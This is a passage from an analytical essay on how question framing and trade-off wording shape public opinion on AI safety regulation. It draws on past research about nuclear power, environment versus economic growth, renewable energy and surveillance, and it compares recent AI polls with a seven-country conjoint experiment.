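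The text made little difference. Of those who heard it, 55% would accept new stations to help tackle climate change, compared with 53% of those who didn't. That is a difference of 2 points, plus or minus about 5 by the simple formula for comparing two groups. The groups differed by a statistically significant amount on only two of the twelve statements. Among those who heard the text, 44% would rather accept nuclear power than put up with the effects of climate change, compared with 38% of those who didn't, and 74% thought saving energy was a better answer than nuclear power, compared with 78%. On both statements, those who heard the text were more favorable to nuclear power, but with twelve independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce two or more significant results about 12% of the time.

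Poortinga and colleagues suggest that many people already had firm beliefs about both subjects. That may be right, but the design would have hidden an effect anyway. The text contained an argument and its counterargument, which could have canceled each other out. It also came near the end of a half-hour interview that had already asked everyone whether nuclear power could help prevent climate change, so even the group without the text had heard the idea a few minutes earlier. The experiment shows that one more balanced exposure had little effect, but it didn't test a one-sided message on people new to the idea.

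In *Assessing the impact of framing on the comparative favourability of nuclear power*, Jones, Eiser and Gamble (2012) tested separate messages adapted from handouts the British government used in its 2007 public consultation on new nuclear power stations. Critics had complained that the consultation tied nuclear power to global warming to get favorable answers. Each participant read one of four texts of about 220 words, on climate change, energy security, nuclear waste or, for the control group, how a nuclear power station works. Participants then used sliders on a computer to design Britain's electricity supply from coal, gas, nuclear power, renewables and imports. The total had to be 100%, and no source could provide more than half.

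The first study had 100 psychology students, 25 for each text. Those who read about climate change included more nuclear power than the control group did, but the difference was barely statistically significant. The texts on energy security and waste had no clear effect. These results initially seemed to support the critics.

But the students' other answers didn't fit. Those who had read about climate change were no more convinced than the others that nuclear power would help to combat it, and they were more worried about nuclear safety than the control group. Jones and colleagues suspected that the sliders had affected the students' choices. The sliders started at Britain's actual mix, with 18% nuclear power and only 4% each for renewables and imports, and students who wanted less coal and gas had to raise another source. They had already raised renewables far above the starting point, so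 some may have turned to nuclear power because it was familiar and already in use.

The second study had 120 participants, and every slider started at 20%. The climate text no longer raised the share of nuclear power significantly. Its readers cut coal and added renewables instead, and so did readers of the text on energy security. A third study, with a more varied group recruited alongside the 2010 national survey, also contradicted the first result.

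The explanation about the sliders is plausible but not proven. In the first study, the differences in coal and gas between the groups were not statistically significant. Jones and colleagues also compared the first two studies directly and found no significant evidence that the texts had worked differently in each. The first result may have been chance in a small sample. Either way, the three studies together give little reason to think the government's climate argument won many people over to nuclear power.

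The second study suggests that people who are told about a threat and offered an unpopular remedy may take the threat seriously but choose another remedy. A politician who warns that patients will die without faster AI could persuade listeners that cures are urgent without persuading them to drop safety tests. Listeners may instead decide that the government should fund more medical research.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

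Reluctant acceptance is the closest older parallel to a trade-off frame for AI because both depend on what people think the alternative is. Someone who would most like AI progress to be both fast and safe may oppose "slowing down AI" when asked about it alone, but accept slower progress if the only alternative is dangerous AI. The second answer shows which of two outcomes they dislike less. An opponent of oversight can reverse the method by asking whether people would accept more risk from AI if the alternative were losing new medicines. A majority of the same public could say yes to both questions in the same week.

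In both cases some people will reject the choice. Britons could point to renewables, which already existed and which most of them preferred. The equivalent for AI is the belief that safety and progress are compatible, but this is less tangible than a wind farm, so people may find it harder to maintain when a question doesn't mention it. To measure reluctance, a pollster could adapt Corner and colleagues' approach and let respondents say that they dislike slower progress but would accept it for the sake of safety.

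This research is hard to apply to AI safety policy mainly because most of the studies measured whether people liked or would accept a technology, not whether they wanted the government to regulate it. Someone can favour nuclear power and still want every plant inspected. In 2005, only a third of Britons felt confident that their government regulated nuclear power adequately, and more than half would have supported new stations if they were safer. We can't tell from the experiments on nanotechnology and nuclear power whether people who like AI more after hearing about its benefits would want fewer rules, or would want it tested because they want to use it more.

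The public also knew little about nanotechnology. People with no settled opinion should be the easiest to move, yet Cobb's frames moved them only modestly, so a single message about AI, which voters have heard party leaders and company executives argue over, might move them less. But people who had barely heard of nanotechnology also had little reason to care about it, and a message about their own job or their mother's cancer treatment could have more force. British opinion on nuclear power is probably a better guide to a public that has feelings about a technology but isn't sure of them. In 2005, 47% said they had strong opinions about nuclear power, 56% had mixed feelings, and 67% said they needed more information to form a clear opinion, so many people must have given more than one of these answers.

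The findings about how people read a question or an argument should apply best to AI, since they depend least on the technology. A condition that grants people something they want will probably raise agreement with an AI policy, as it did with nuclear power, and a concrete loss will probably sway people more than an abstract one. Kahan's result applies only in part. Values may well divide people's reactions to balanced information about AI, but the sides could be different. A conservative who trusts business might still want strict rules for AI if they think it threatens families or religion. An egalitarian might welcome AI that brings cheap medical advice to the poor and resent rules that delay it.

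## What happens when protection and growth are presented as compatible instead of opposed?

Britons who disliked nuclear power could avoid choosing between nuclear power and climate change by pointing to renewables. On and off since 1984, the polling firm Gallup has asked Americans a question with no such third option. Interviewers read out two statements, in varying order, and ask which one the respondent agrees with more. One gives priority to protecting the environment, "even at the risk of curbing economic growth", and the other to economic growth, "even if the environment suffers to some extent" (Gallup, 2023).

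Progress in this question means economic growth. The trade-offs in the two statements aren't equally strong. In the first, growth is only at risk, while in the second the environment does suffer, which could lead some people to favor the environment. Gallup has kept the wording the same, so the answers are comparable over time, but they can't be used to measure the size of this effect.

Americans have usually prioritized the environment over economic growth. The environment led by 61% to 28% in 1984 and by 71% to 19% in 1990. Growth moved ahead in 2009, after the financial crisis, and led by 54% to 36% in March 2011. The environment then recovered, reaching 65% in 2019, and led by 58% to 34% in March 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans' Rating of Environment Hits New Low*. An earlier report, Gallup's *Americans Firm in Prioritizing Economy Over Environment*, noted that since 2001 the answers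 had mostly followed how people felt about the economy. These changes are not framing effects, because Gallup presented the choice the same way each time.

### Letting people answer "both"

Few people volunteer that protection and growth deserve equal priority, but when a pollster offers that answer, it becomes the most popular one in most countries. Gallup's interviewers record "equal priority" if a respondent volunteers it, and only 3% to 7% have done so in any survey since 2001. GlobeScan's *Public Opinion Is Moving beyond Growth at Any Cost* (2026) reports a 2025 online survey that used nearly the same two statements as Gallup and added a third, that both goals should have equal priority. Half of Americans chose the third statement, as did an average of 48% of people across 15 countries. In Gallup's March 2026 poll, the two standard answers took 92%, leaving at most 8% for equal priority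 and no opinion combined. The two firms recruit and interview people differently, but that could hardly explain a gap of more than 40 points.

GlobeScan interprets its result as a change in public opinion, because only 16% chose equal priority in 2017, and only 3% in the United States. But the 2017 interviews took place in person or by telephone, and GlobeScan doesn't say whether interviewers read that option aloud. The American figure is close to the 5% who volunteered the same answer to Gallup that year, as we would expect if they hadn't. *Environment-Economy Trade-offs and Forest Environmentalism* (Hand and Macheski, 2003) also cites a survey from 1994 in which 74% of Americans already said there didn't necessarily have to be a choice between protection and growth.

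Kaplowitz, Lupi and colleagues (2013), in *Exploring the middle ground between environmental protection and economic growth*, tested a different set of answers to the usual two-way question and found that most respondents saw the goals as compatible. They warned that leaving out a middle answer may misclassify these people and lead more of them to skip the question. A series of polls by the firm Cambridge Reports, which asked people to sacrifice either growth or the environment, shows some sign of skipping, with as many as 42% saying they didn't know. But that series offered "don't know" as an answer, and fewer of Gallup's respondents had no opinion, so the lack of a middle answer can't fully explain the 42%.

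People who give environmental protection and economic growth equal priority may still believe that the two conflict and want the government to split the difference, whereas saying it doesn't have to be a choice is a claim about how the economy works. GlobeScan treats equal priority as a rejection of zero-sum thinking, which its question doesn't establish. *Challenges in Assessing Public Opinion on Economic Growth Versus Environment* (Drews, Antal and van den Bergh, 2018), a review of many European and American surveys, is more cautious. It found that the most common view seemed to be that the goals were compatible, but that some people who held it may not have had stable opinions, and that the public knew little about economic growth, including how fast it had been. When people had to choose, they put the environment first in most surveys and countries.

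People seem less convinced that economic growth and environmental protection are compatible when researchers ask about it in detail. In *Mutually Reinforcing or Excluding?*, Wonneberger, Azrout and colleagues (2025) had 1,863 Dutch adults rate four statements, such as "Economic growth always harms the environment", on a seven-point scale. The average score for compatibility was 3.74, slightly below the midpoint. But one of the statements was that limited natural resources mean the economy can't always keep growing, and a person could agree with that and still think a cleaner economy could grow for decades.

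The Dutch survey also found that people who felt more threatened by climate change saw protection and growth as less compatible, while people who were optimistic about the economy saw them as more compatible. Both links were weak, and a single survey can't show what caused them. If something similar holds for AI, the people who fear AI most will find the complementarity frame least believable. That may not matter much, since they probably favor oversight already. Campaigners most need to persuade people who are excited about AI, and those people may be the most willing to believe that a country can have both.

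### Does "both" mean weaker support for rules?

A politician could easily mistake a "both" answer for lukewarm support. Hand and Macheski had data that bear on this, from a telephone survey of 844 adults in the state of Georgia in 1996. The question was about managing forests, and it opened by saying that many such issues involved "difficult trade-offs". It then offered four answers:

| Answer | Share who chose it |
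|---|---|
| Environment has the highest priority, even if it hurts the economy | 8.5% |
| Both are important, but the environment should come first | 72.1% |
| Both are important, but the economy should come first | 13.3% |
| Economy has the highest priority, even if it hurts the environment | 5.3% |

A forced choice would have hidden how moderate most of these people were, but it would probably still have shown which side most of them favored, since about 81% leaned toward the environment.

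The moderates were also just as willing to accept rules. Among those who said both were important but put the environment first, 89% agreed that the government should limit private property rights if necessary to protect the environment, compared with 88% of those who would protect the environment even at the economy's expense. Even in the two groups that put the economy first, about two-thirds or more agreed. People who say they want both safety and progress from AI may therefore support a strict testing law as firmly as those who would give up progress for safety, though it is easier to agree to limit property rights in general than to agree to a particular law.

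The forced choice may also be a poor measure of how much people value growth. British Election Study data in Kenny's *Environment Versus Economy Trade-Off Questions* indicate that such questions mainly measure attitudes to the environment, which are separable from broader economic attitudes. By analogy, if a poll makes people choose between safe AI and fast AI, a large vote for safety could include both people who care a great deal about progress and people who don't care about it at all.

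### A price on the electricity bill

People who choose the environment over "economic growth" may not be thinking of any particular loss. Nadeau and colleagues (2022), in *Environment versus economy policy preferences*, asked people who had put the environment first whether they would still do so if it had direct economic costs, and substantially fewer did. Some of this drop may come from the follow-up rather than the costs, because asking someone the same thing twice can suggest that their first answer was wrong.

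An experiment on renewable energy avoids this problem. Stokes and Warshaw (2017), in *Renewable energy policy design and framing influence public support*, asked 2,500 Americans in August 2016 about an imaginary bill that would require their state to get 35% of its electricity from renewable sources by 2025. Each person read a random selection of facts and arguments about the bill, then said how strongly they supported or opposed it. For each topic, the people who read nothing about it served as the control group. The design resembles a conjoint experiment, except that people judged one bill instead of choosing between two.

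| What people read about the bill | Change in the share supporting it |
|---|---|
| It would probably add $2 a month to each electricity bill | −6 points |
| It would probably add $10 a month | −13 points |
| Experts predict that it would not create many jobs | −3 points |
| Experts predict several thousand new jobs in the state | +7 points |
| Supporters argue that it would reduce harmful air pollution | +7 points |
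| Most Republican state legislators support such rules | +5.5 points |

The $10 increase in bills lowered support by almost twice as much as jobs or clean air raised it. Stokes and Warshaw conclude that emphasizing an increase of this size would probably reduce support more than any of the favorable messages would raise it. They also point out that a state would take many years to add that much to bills.

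This suggests, but doesn't establish, that costs have a stronger effect than benefits. If the groups were equal in size, about 830 people read each version, and the simple formula for comparing two groups gives each effect a margin of error of nearly 5 points. The 13-point drop is 6 points larger than the 7-point rise from jobs, but the margin of error on that difference is nearly 7 points.

The comparison also depends on the size of the price increase. A $2 increase lowered support for the bill by 6 points, slightly less than either benefit raised it. On the study's four-point scale, which also recorded changes in how strongly people felt, the $2 increase had the larger effect, lowering the average by 0.18 while jobs and clean air raised it by 0.12 and 0.13. There is no set way to weigh a price increase against several thousand jobs, so a researcher could make either side look stronger by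 choosing a larger number for it.

Making the increase five times larger only about doubled its effect. One explanation is that much of the damage comes from hearing that bills will rise at all, and the exact amount matters less. If so, the vague clause "even if it slows innovation" might do much of the harm that a clause about a five-year delay would. But the margins of error are wide enough that the true effects could be closer to proportional.

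A policy can keep majority support even when the survey question mentions a trade-off. Stokes and Warshaw also analyzed a 2014 survey of more than 56,000 Americans on whether they supported a renewable energy requirement "even if electricity prices increase a little". In the vast majority of states, most people supported it. The clause may have lowered support, but the survey had no version without it, so we can't say by how much.

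### When joint benefits did little

The complementarity frame relies on what climate researchers call co-benefits, which are good effects of a climate policy other than limiting climate change, such as clean air and jobs. In 2012 the psychologist Paul Bain and colleagues reported that people who denied climate change became more willing to take environmental action after reading that it would bring economic and technological development or a more caring community. Their 2016 survey of more than 6,000 people in 24 countries found that those who expected such benefits were more motivated to act on climate change, whether or not they were convinced it was real.

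The larger study, though, measured beliefs people already had and didn't assign them at random. Someone who already wants to act on climate change has a reason to believe that acting will also help the economy. So we can't infer from the correlation how a doubter would respond to a campaign about the benefits.

Bernauer and McGrath (2016), in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, ran two American experiments with a combined 1,664 participants. They randomly assigned people to read that climate policy would reduce climate risks, help the economy, build community or protect health, using some wording from Bain's 2012 experiment. Which text people read made almost no difference to their support for climate policy, their willingness to change their own behavior or their willingness to act as environmental citizens. Among people who doubted that climate change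 was serious, some estimates pointed toward lower support after the alternative messages, but these differences weren't statistically significant.

These results don't necessarily contradict the renewable energy experiment, because the two studies made different comparisons. Stokes and Warshaw compared people who read about a benefit with people who read nothing on that topic. Bernauer and McGrath compared co-benefits with the standard argument about climate risks, as Climate Home News also described it. If the standard argument and the economic argument each raised support by 5 points, this comparison would show no difference. Their finding that co-benefits work no better than the usual argument for climate policy therefore leaves open whether co-benefits work better than no argument at all.

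The messages also differed in kind. "Several thousand jobs in your state" is a prediction about one imaginary bill, so most participants could not have heard it before. That climate policy can be good for the economy is a general argument that Americans had been hearing for years, and Bernauer and McGrath think this earlier exposure, called pretreatment, largely explains their result. The renewable energy experiment supports them, because it also included messages about climate change, and none of those had a detectable effect, whether they argued for the bill, against it, or both.

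Chance may have contributed as well. Even if Bernauer and McGrath had divided all 1,664 people between only two texts, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would have been almost 5 points for a yes-or-no question. They used more than two texts, so the actual margin was larger. They acknowledge that they might have missed a real effect. But they also suspect that journals publish fewer studies that find no effect, which would make reframing look more effective in published research than it is.

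They advise policymakers to keep climate risk as the main justification, since time and public attention are limited and the gain from switching to another justification is uncertain. For AI, that would mean defending safety rules mainly by arguing that they make people safer. This seems sensible when the alternative is a general promise that safety is good for innovation, but less clearly right when there is a concrete and credible benefit to offer, such as hospitals adopting a diagnostic tool two years sooner because an independent laboratory has tested it.

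### Privacy, security and trust

The studies of energy and the environment mostly assumed the conflict or told people about it. Research on surveillance examined whether people perceive a conflict at all. Politicians often present surveillance as a bargain in which citizens give up some privacy or liberty for more security.

Davis and Silver's *Civil Liberties vs. Security* (2004), which used a national survey from shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001, found that Americans who felt more threatened were less supportive of civil liberties. But this depended on trust in government. People with little trust were less willing to trade liberty for security, however threatened they felt. African Americans were also much less willing to make that trade. Michigan State University's *Americans Unwilling to Give Up Civil Liberties in Exchange for Enhanced Security* (2002) reported that 84%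 of Americans were concerned about another attack, yet a majority wouldn't give up civil liberties for more security.

Trust might matter because it changes what people expect to get. In 2012 Vincenzo Pavone and Sara Degli Esposti published a study of Europeans who had discussed surveillance technologies in group meetings and answered a questionnaire. Participants who distrusted the authorities thought the technologies would invade their privacy without making them safer, while those who trusted the authorities thought they would be safer and lose no privacy. Hardly anyone described trading privacy for safety.

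This resembles the affect heuristic, except that the general feeling is about the people in charge rather than the technology. It also means that a question such as "How much privacy would you give up for more security?" fits neither group, because one doesn't expect to gain any security and the other doesn't expect to lose any privacy.

European research projects pursued the idea on a larger scale. PRISMS (2013) set out to survey people across the European Union to learn whether they evaluate security technologies as a trade-off at all. A sister project, SurPRISE, started from the same doubt, according to its *Final Report Summary*. At 12 citizen summits in nine countries, participants produced ten criteria for an acceptable security policy, which Pavone, Ball and colleagues analyze in *Beyond the security paradox*. The criteria cover the conditions, purposes and rules under which authorities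 may use a technology. People who discuss surveillance at a summit will think about such details more than people answering a telephone poll, so the summits probably overstate how much ordinary voters think about them.

People's beliefs about whether a trade-off exists determine how they respond to a frame, even when those beliefs are wrong. For example, people who trust the police may see no trade-off in a camera that records every passer-by, though it still takes some of their privacy. Someone who doubts that government inspectors understand AI may expect a testing rule to slow progress without making anyone safer. Telling that person that the rule will also help innovation is unlikely to persuade them, because they doubt that it will improve safety. A better message would explain who does the tests and what happens when a system fails.

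Unlike surveillance, which gives the government power over citizens, an AI testing rule gives it power mainly over companies. Someone who distrusts the government may distrust the companies more.

### Testing whether costs have more force than benefits

If naming a cost lowers support more than naming a joint benefit raises it, opponents of AI safety rules have an advantage even when both sides have equally good arguments. Loss aversion predicts this difference in effect, and the result for the $10 electricity increase is consistent with it. But no experiment described so far gave people a cost and a benefit of the same size and kind. In the renewable energy study, no participants were told that the bill would *lower* their electricity costs by $10. The study also gave the two claims different degrees of authority, presenting the price increase as a likely result of the bill and clean air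 as something its supporters argued.

A fair test for AI would use three groups. One would read that a testing rule would delay new medicines by six months, one that it would bring them six months sooner because hospitals would trust them, and one would read about the rule alone. The asymmetry is then

(control − cost) − (benefit − control).

In an invented example, support is 60% in the control group, 50% among people told about a cost and 64% among people told about a benefit. The cost lowers support by 10 points and the benefit raises it by 4, so the effect of the cost is 6 points larger.

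That result could occur even if people weighed costs and benefits equally. If 90% of people support a rule before anyone mentions a cost or benefit, a benefit can add at most 10 points, while a cost can remove many more. Asking how strongly people support the rule reduces this problem, because a benefit can then strengthen support among people who already said yes. The cost could also have a larger effect because it is new information. Most people may already assume that safety rules have good effects but never have thought about delay. A researcher could check this by asking people beforehand how they expect the rule to affect new medicines.

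The test also needs a large sample because the control group's result enters the formula twice, which doubles the effect of its sampling error. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the 6-point asymmetry would be about 7.4 points, even though the 10-point drop would be clearly detectable. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 6,100 people in each group, more than twice as many as Stokes and Warshaw had in their whole experiment.

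## What do people choose when AI polls set safety against progress?

Pollsters now ask about AI much as Gallup asks about the environment and economic growth, by offering two options, each with a downside. Respondents choose safety over progress by wider margins than Gallup's respondents usually choose the environment over growth.

In 2025, Gallup surveyed American adults with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that wants the United States to stay ahead in technology. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 80% wanted the government to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly. The polling firm Change Research asked 2,299 registered voters a similar question from March 23 to 28 that year (Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*), and published the answers in *How Voters View AI Safety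 and Innovation*. Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters its own version from May 15 to 18, 2026, using one Democratic and one Republican polling firm. Progress meant faster AI development in Gallup's question and innovation in the other two, though Change Research also mentioned competitiveness.

| Poll | Safety option | Progress option | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, for Gallup | 80%: "maintain rules for AI safety and data security", even if AI develops more slowly | 9%: develop AI "as quickly as possible", even if that means reducing those rules | 11% |
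| Change Research | 62%: "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation" | 20%: "fewer rules to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if it increases AI risk" | 18% |
| Fox News | 80%: "Protecting public interests, even if it slows innovation" | 19%: "Promoting innovation, even if it increases risks to the public" | under 1% |

Gallup and Fox News both found that 80% of people chose safety, but they treated people who didn't readily pick a side differently. Gallup let people say they were unsure, while Fox News interviewers replied, "Well, if you had to pick", when someone said both goals mattered. Among people who picked a side, about 90% chose safety in Gallup's poll, 81% in Fox News' and 76% in Change Research's.

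Wording may explain some of the remaining differences between the polls. Gallup's word "maintain" implies that the country already has safety rules and would lose them if AI developed faster. Change Research asked about "strict" rules, and someone can want rules without wanting strict ones. The Fox News question used the phrase "public interests", which could cover jobs and privacy as well as safety. These explanations are guesses, because the polls also differed in their samples and dates.

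The forced-choice format alone can't explain the 61-point margin on AI, because another forced choice in the same Fox News poll produced a much closer result. Interviewers asked whether welfare programs should prevent fraud, even if some eligible people lose benefits, or ensure benefits, even if that means some fraud. They again pressed people who wanted both, and respondents favored ensuring benefits by 56% to 43%.

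Party made little difference. In Gallup's poll, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans chose safety, and in the Fox News poll the figures were 83% and 77%. Age mattered more. Among voters under 30, 66% put the public's interests first, compared with 88% of those 65 and over (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). But five months earlier, when Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development and staying ahead of countries like China, younger voters were the more cautious group (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Perhaps younger and older voters understood the two questions differently. The samples within each age group were also small, so I wouldn't draw conclusions from the difference.

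### Answers to slightly different questions

Support looks even higher in a more recent poll, but it didn't make people choose between two goals. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, reports that 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. The question mentioned this downside of the standards but not how opposing them might affect risk.

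Quinnipiac also offered respondents four options for the pace of AI development. Slowing down was the choice of 47%, while 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Many Americans would therefore not see slower development as much of a sacrifice, and some would see it as a benefit.

Many Americans value progress as well as safety. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll from September 2026 that asked people to rate each goal separately. About 8 in 10 called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and about half said the same of promoting innovation. Those shares add up to about 130%, so at least about 30% of adults must have rated both goals that highly. In the Fox News poll, they would have had to choose between the two. Labow reports that similar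 shares of Democrats and Republicans gave innovation high priority, although their leaders' speeches suggest less agreement.

Supporting AI safety rules doesn't always mean supporting government control. In Gallup's survey, 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, but 54% said the US government should write them and 53% said companies should write them together. While 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, 48% wanted the government to do it. Gallup didn't ask which rules people would keep.

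### Britain and other countries

British support for safety varies with the benefit that people would give up. *UK Compass* describes a survey that Diffusion and CPS Insights ran in December 2025. YouGov collected the data, and the effective sample after weighting was 2,774 adults. The survey set safety against economic opportunity in six policy areas. On independent oversight, digital sovereignty, copyright and child safety, people chose the more protective side by ratios of between three to one and seven to one. They were almost evenly divided on digital identity and on sharing National Health Service (NHS) patient data with technology companies, with a gap of 7 points on patient data.

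*UK Compass* argues that the public's demand for regulation is "not an artefact of how you ask the question". That is probably true of the general demand, since separate surveys keep finding it. In late 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that 89% wanted safety to take priority over speed. But in Diffusion's own survey, answers varied greatly across the six trade-offs, so whether Britons choose safety or progress depends on the trade-off they are given.

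In the question about patient data, progress meant better services from a health system that nearly everyone uses. That fits the finding from nanotechnology that specific benefits persuade people more than general ones. But the question also involved a different risk, about who sees a patient's records, and someone could accept that risk while still wanting strict tests for powerful AI.

In the survey, 85% said Britain needs stronger laws to make AI safe, while 10% preferred voluntary industry guidelines. Both options are ways of controlling AI, and neither, as *UK Compass* describes them, mentions any loss of progress. The result is good evidence that people want binding rules, but it doesn't show how much progress they would give up to get them.

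AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) covers more countries but uses a looser question. In April 2025, the Dutch research program surveyed 6,961 people aged 18 to 70 in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States. Respondents chose three aspects of life that AI regulation should protect. Human rights ranked first in every country, followed by national security in Denmark and the Netherlands and economic well-being in the other four. Technological innovation ranked lower, though it drew notable support in Japan, South Africa and the United States.

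AlgoSoc takes this as evidence against deregulation, and other answers support that view, since people didn't want companies to develop AI free of government restrictions. But the ranking doesn't set safety against progress, because economic well-being, which ranked very high, is a kind of progress. The question is also worded as if regulation can protect innovation, which is close to a complementarity frame. Respondents also wanted the rules to cover only high-risk systems, and many were ambivalent about how governments should regulate.

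### A conjoint experiment in seven countries

The most detailed evidence from outside the United States comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. The survey company Dynata recruited them online and set quotas for age, gender and education.

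Each participant compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, three about the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. Before each set, participants read a short text on both the benefits and the dangers of AI in that field. The text on the workplace, for example, mentioned productivity and economic growth but also the loss of jobs. The proposals varied at random in three ways:

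| Feature | Possible values |
|---|---|
| What the rules would strengthen | "people's safety against AI harms", or "technological innovation in AI" |
| Who would develop them | Government authorities, or technology firms |
| Where they would apply | Nationally, or internationally |

Participants chose one proposal from each pair and then rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

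The purpose of the rules mattered most. Proposals aimed at safety beat those aimed at innovation by 12.5 percentage points (Lundgren and Tallberg report 12). The gap was similar in all three fields, at about 12 points for the workplace and policing and 14 for warfare. Having governments rather than companies develop the rules and applying them internationally rather than nationally each added only about 3 points.

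A gap of 12 points doesn't mean that 12% more people support safety. Half of the proposals were for safety and half for innovation, and the average proposal wins half its contests, so the two win rates must lie equally far from 50%:

safety: 50% + 12.5/2 ≈ 56%

innovation: 50% − 12.5/2 ≈ 44%

Compared with 80% to 19%, that looks like a very weak preference. Part of the difference comes from the arithmetic of conjoint experiments. In many pairs both proposals had the same purpose. When two safety proposals meet, one wins and one loses whatever people think of safety, which pulls the average toward 50%. The survey software excluded only pairs that were identical in all three features, so the purposes matched in 3 of every 7 pairs. If x is how often safety won when it faced innovation, then

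(3/7) × 50% + (4/7) × x = 56.3%,

which makes x about 61%. Lundgren and Tallberg don't report this figure, but it follows from their design, and it is the fairer one to set beside a poll. The same correction gives these estimates for each country:

| Country | Gap between safety and innovation | Safety's win rate in all pairs | Safety's win rate against innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 22 points | 61% | 69% |
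| Germany | 21 | 60% | 68% |
| United States | 17 | 58% | 65% |
| South Africa | 14 | 57% | 62% |
| Brazil | 9 | 55% | 58% |
| India | 3 | 52% | 53% |
| China | 1 | 51% | 51% |

### Why polls give larger majorities

In the United States, then, safety won about 65% of its direct contests with innovation, while 80% of voters chose the public's interests in the Fox News poll. Those results can both be true of the same public. Suppose that 80% of Americans lean toward safety and 20% toward innovation, and that everyone follows their leaning in three of every four pairs but decides the fourth on some other basis. Safety then wins

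0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.65,

or 65% of the time. The same figure would also appear if 65% of Americans always chose safety and 35% never did. A conjoint experiment mixes together how many people prefer something and how consistently they act on it, so its win rates can't tell us the size of a majority.

People had many reasons to choose against their general leaning toward safety or innovation. Someone who favors safety but distrusts technology companies might pick an innovation proposal run by the government over a safety proposal run by firms. Who ran the rules made little difference on average, but strong opposing preferences can cancel each other out.

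Others weren't reading closely. About 39% of participants failed a demanding attention check. The proposal listed first won 56% of the time, even though the order was random, which shows that something besides the content decided many of the choices. This didn't favor safety or innovation, because each appeared first equally often. Lundgren and Tallberg found slightly stronger preferences among people who passed the check.

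The innovation option was also much milder in the experiment than in the polls, and I suspect this matters more than inattention. Gallup's progress option meant reducing safety rules, and Fox News' meant more risk to the public. In the experiment, the innovation proposals were still proposals to regulate AI, with no mention of anyone being less safe, and the safety proposals didn't mention slowing anything down.

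The ratings fit this explanation. Switching a proposal's purpose from innovation to safety raised its rating by only 0.22 points on the seven-point scale. According to Lundgren and Tallberg's estimates, even the least popular combination, national rules written by technology firms to promote innovation, would get about 4.5, above the neutral point of 4. The most popular, international rules written by governments for safety, would get about 4.8. Most people seem to have found both safety and innovation proposals acceptable and liked the safety ones a little more.

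Neither method gives the true level of support for safety. The forced-choice polls are more relevant when a legislature is deciding whether to weaken a testing law to speed up AI, while the experiment is more relevant when it has already decided to regulate and must choose what to emphasize.

### Who puts safety first?

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that citizens in all seven countries prioritize safety, but the evidence for China and India is weak. The gap in China was 1.3 points. If people there had no preference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 7% of the time (p = 0.072), which is above the usual 5% limit for statistical significance. India's gap also narrowly missed significance. Both gaps became significant when Lundgren and Tallberg removed the survey weights, which had counted some Indian participants more than 17 times as heavily as the average one.

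For China, the size of the gap is more informative than the p-value. The margin of error was only about 1.4 points, so any preference is small, even if it isn't zero. India's margin was more than twice as wide, and a gap of 6 points would still be compatible with the data.

Chinese respondents agreed more strongly than those in any other country that AI requires regulation, with an average of 5.6 out of 7. They also had the strongest preference for government authority over technology firms. But they had little preference between rules that served safety and rules that served innovation, so their support for regulation doesn't show that they favored safety over progress.

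Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may care more about growth through technology because both countries have large AI sectors and are at earlier stages of economic development. This is plausible, but seven countries are too few to show whether it is right. Britain and the United States also have large AI sectors, yet people there had a strong preference for safety. South Africa is much poorer than either, and the preference for safety there was nearly as strong as in the United States.

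People's preferences were more closely linked to their views of AI than to their politics. Those who saw AI as a risk rather than an opportunity preferred safety more strongly, as did those who found its consequences unpredictable or expected it to affect them badly. Left-right ideology made little difference, but Lundgren and Tallberg measured it with three questions about incomes, ownership of business and who should provide for people, so they could have missed divisions over religion or national strength. Still, the result is consistent with the small party gaps in the American polls.

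Social position mattered more. Among the 1,632 highly educated participants with a high income and a professional or managerial job, the preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker than among people with none of these advantages. Knowledge of AI doesn't seem to explain the difference, because people who answered three factual questions about AI correctly preferred safety about as much as everyone else. If legislators and their advisers resemble the advantaged group, they may underestimate how much other people want safety to come first.

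Some of the elite gap may reflect differences between countries. In India 48% of participants counted as having high incomes, and in China 35%, compared with about 13% in Germany, Britain and the United States. The elite group therefore probably included many people from the two countries with the weakest preference for safety. Differences between countries may also explain some of the elite gap in perceived risk, since Chinese participants were the most optimistic about AI. The elite results are also tentative because Lundgren and Tallberg hadn't planned the comparison before they collected the data.

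### No proposal offered both

The introduction to the experiment told participants that some proposals aim to strengthen safety "while other proposals aim to strengthen technological innovation". No proposal aimed at both. People who believe that safety rules help innovation might have chosen safety to get both, and people who think innovation will make AI safer might have chosen innovation for the same reason. Their answers would look the same as those of people who care about only one.

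The experiment therefore measures which aim people put first and doesn't test a complementarity frame. To test one, a researcher could add a third purpose, strengthening both safety and innovation, and see how often people choose it over each of the others. But this option would have an unfair advantage because it offers more and requires no trade-off. A better test would keep the proposals the same and randomly assign participants to read beforehand that safety rules help innovation, that they hold it back, or, in a control group, neither claim.

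## How much do the answers depend on how the question is worded?

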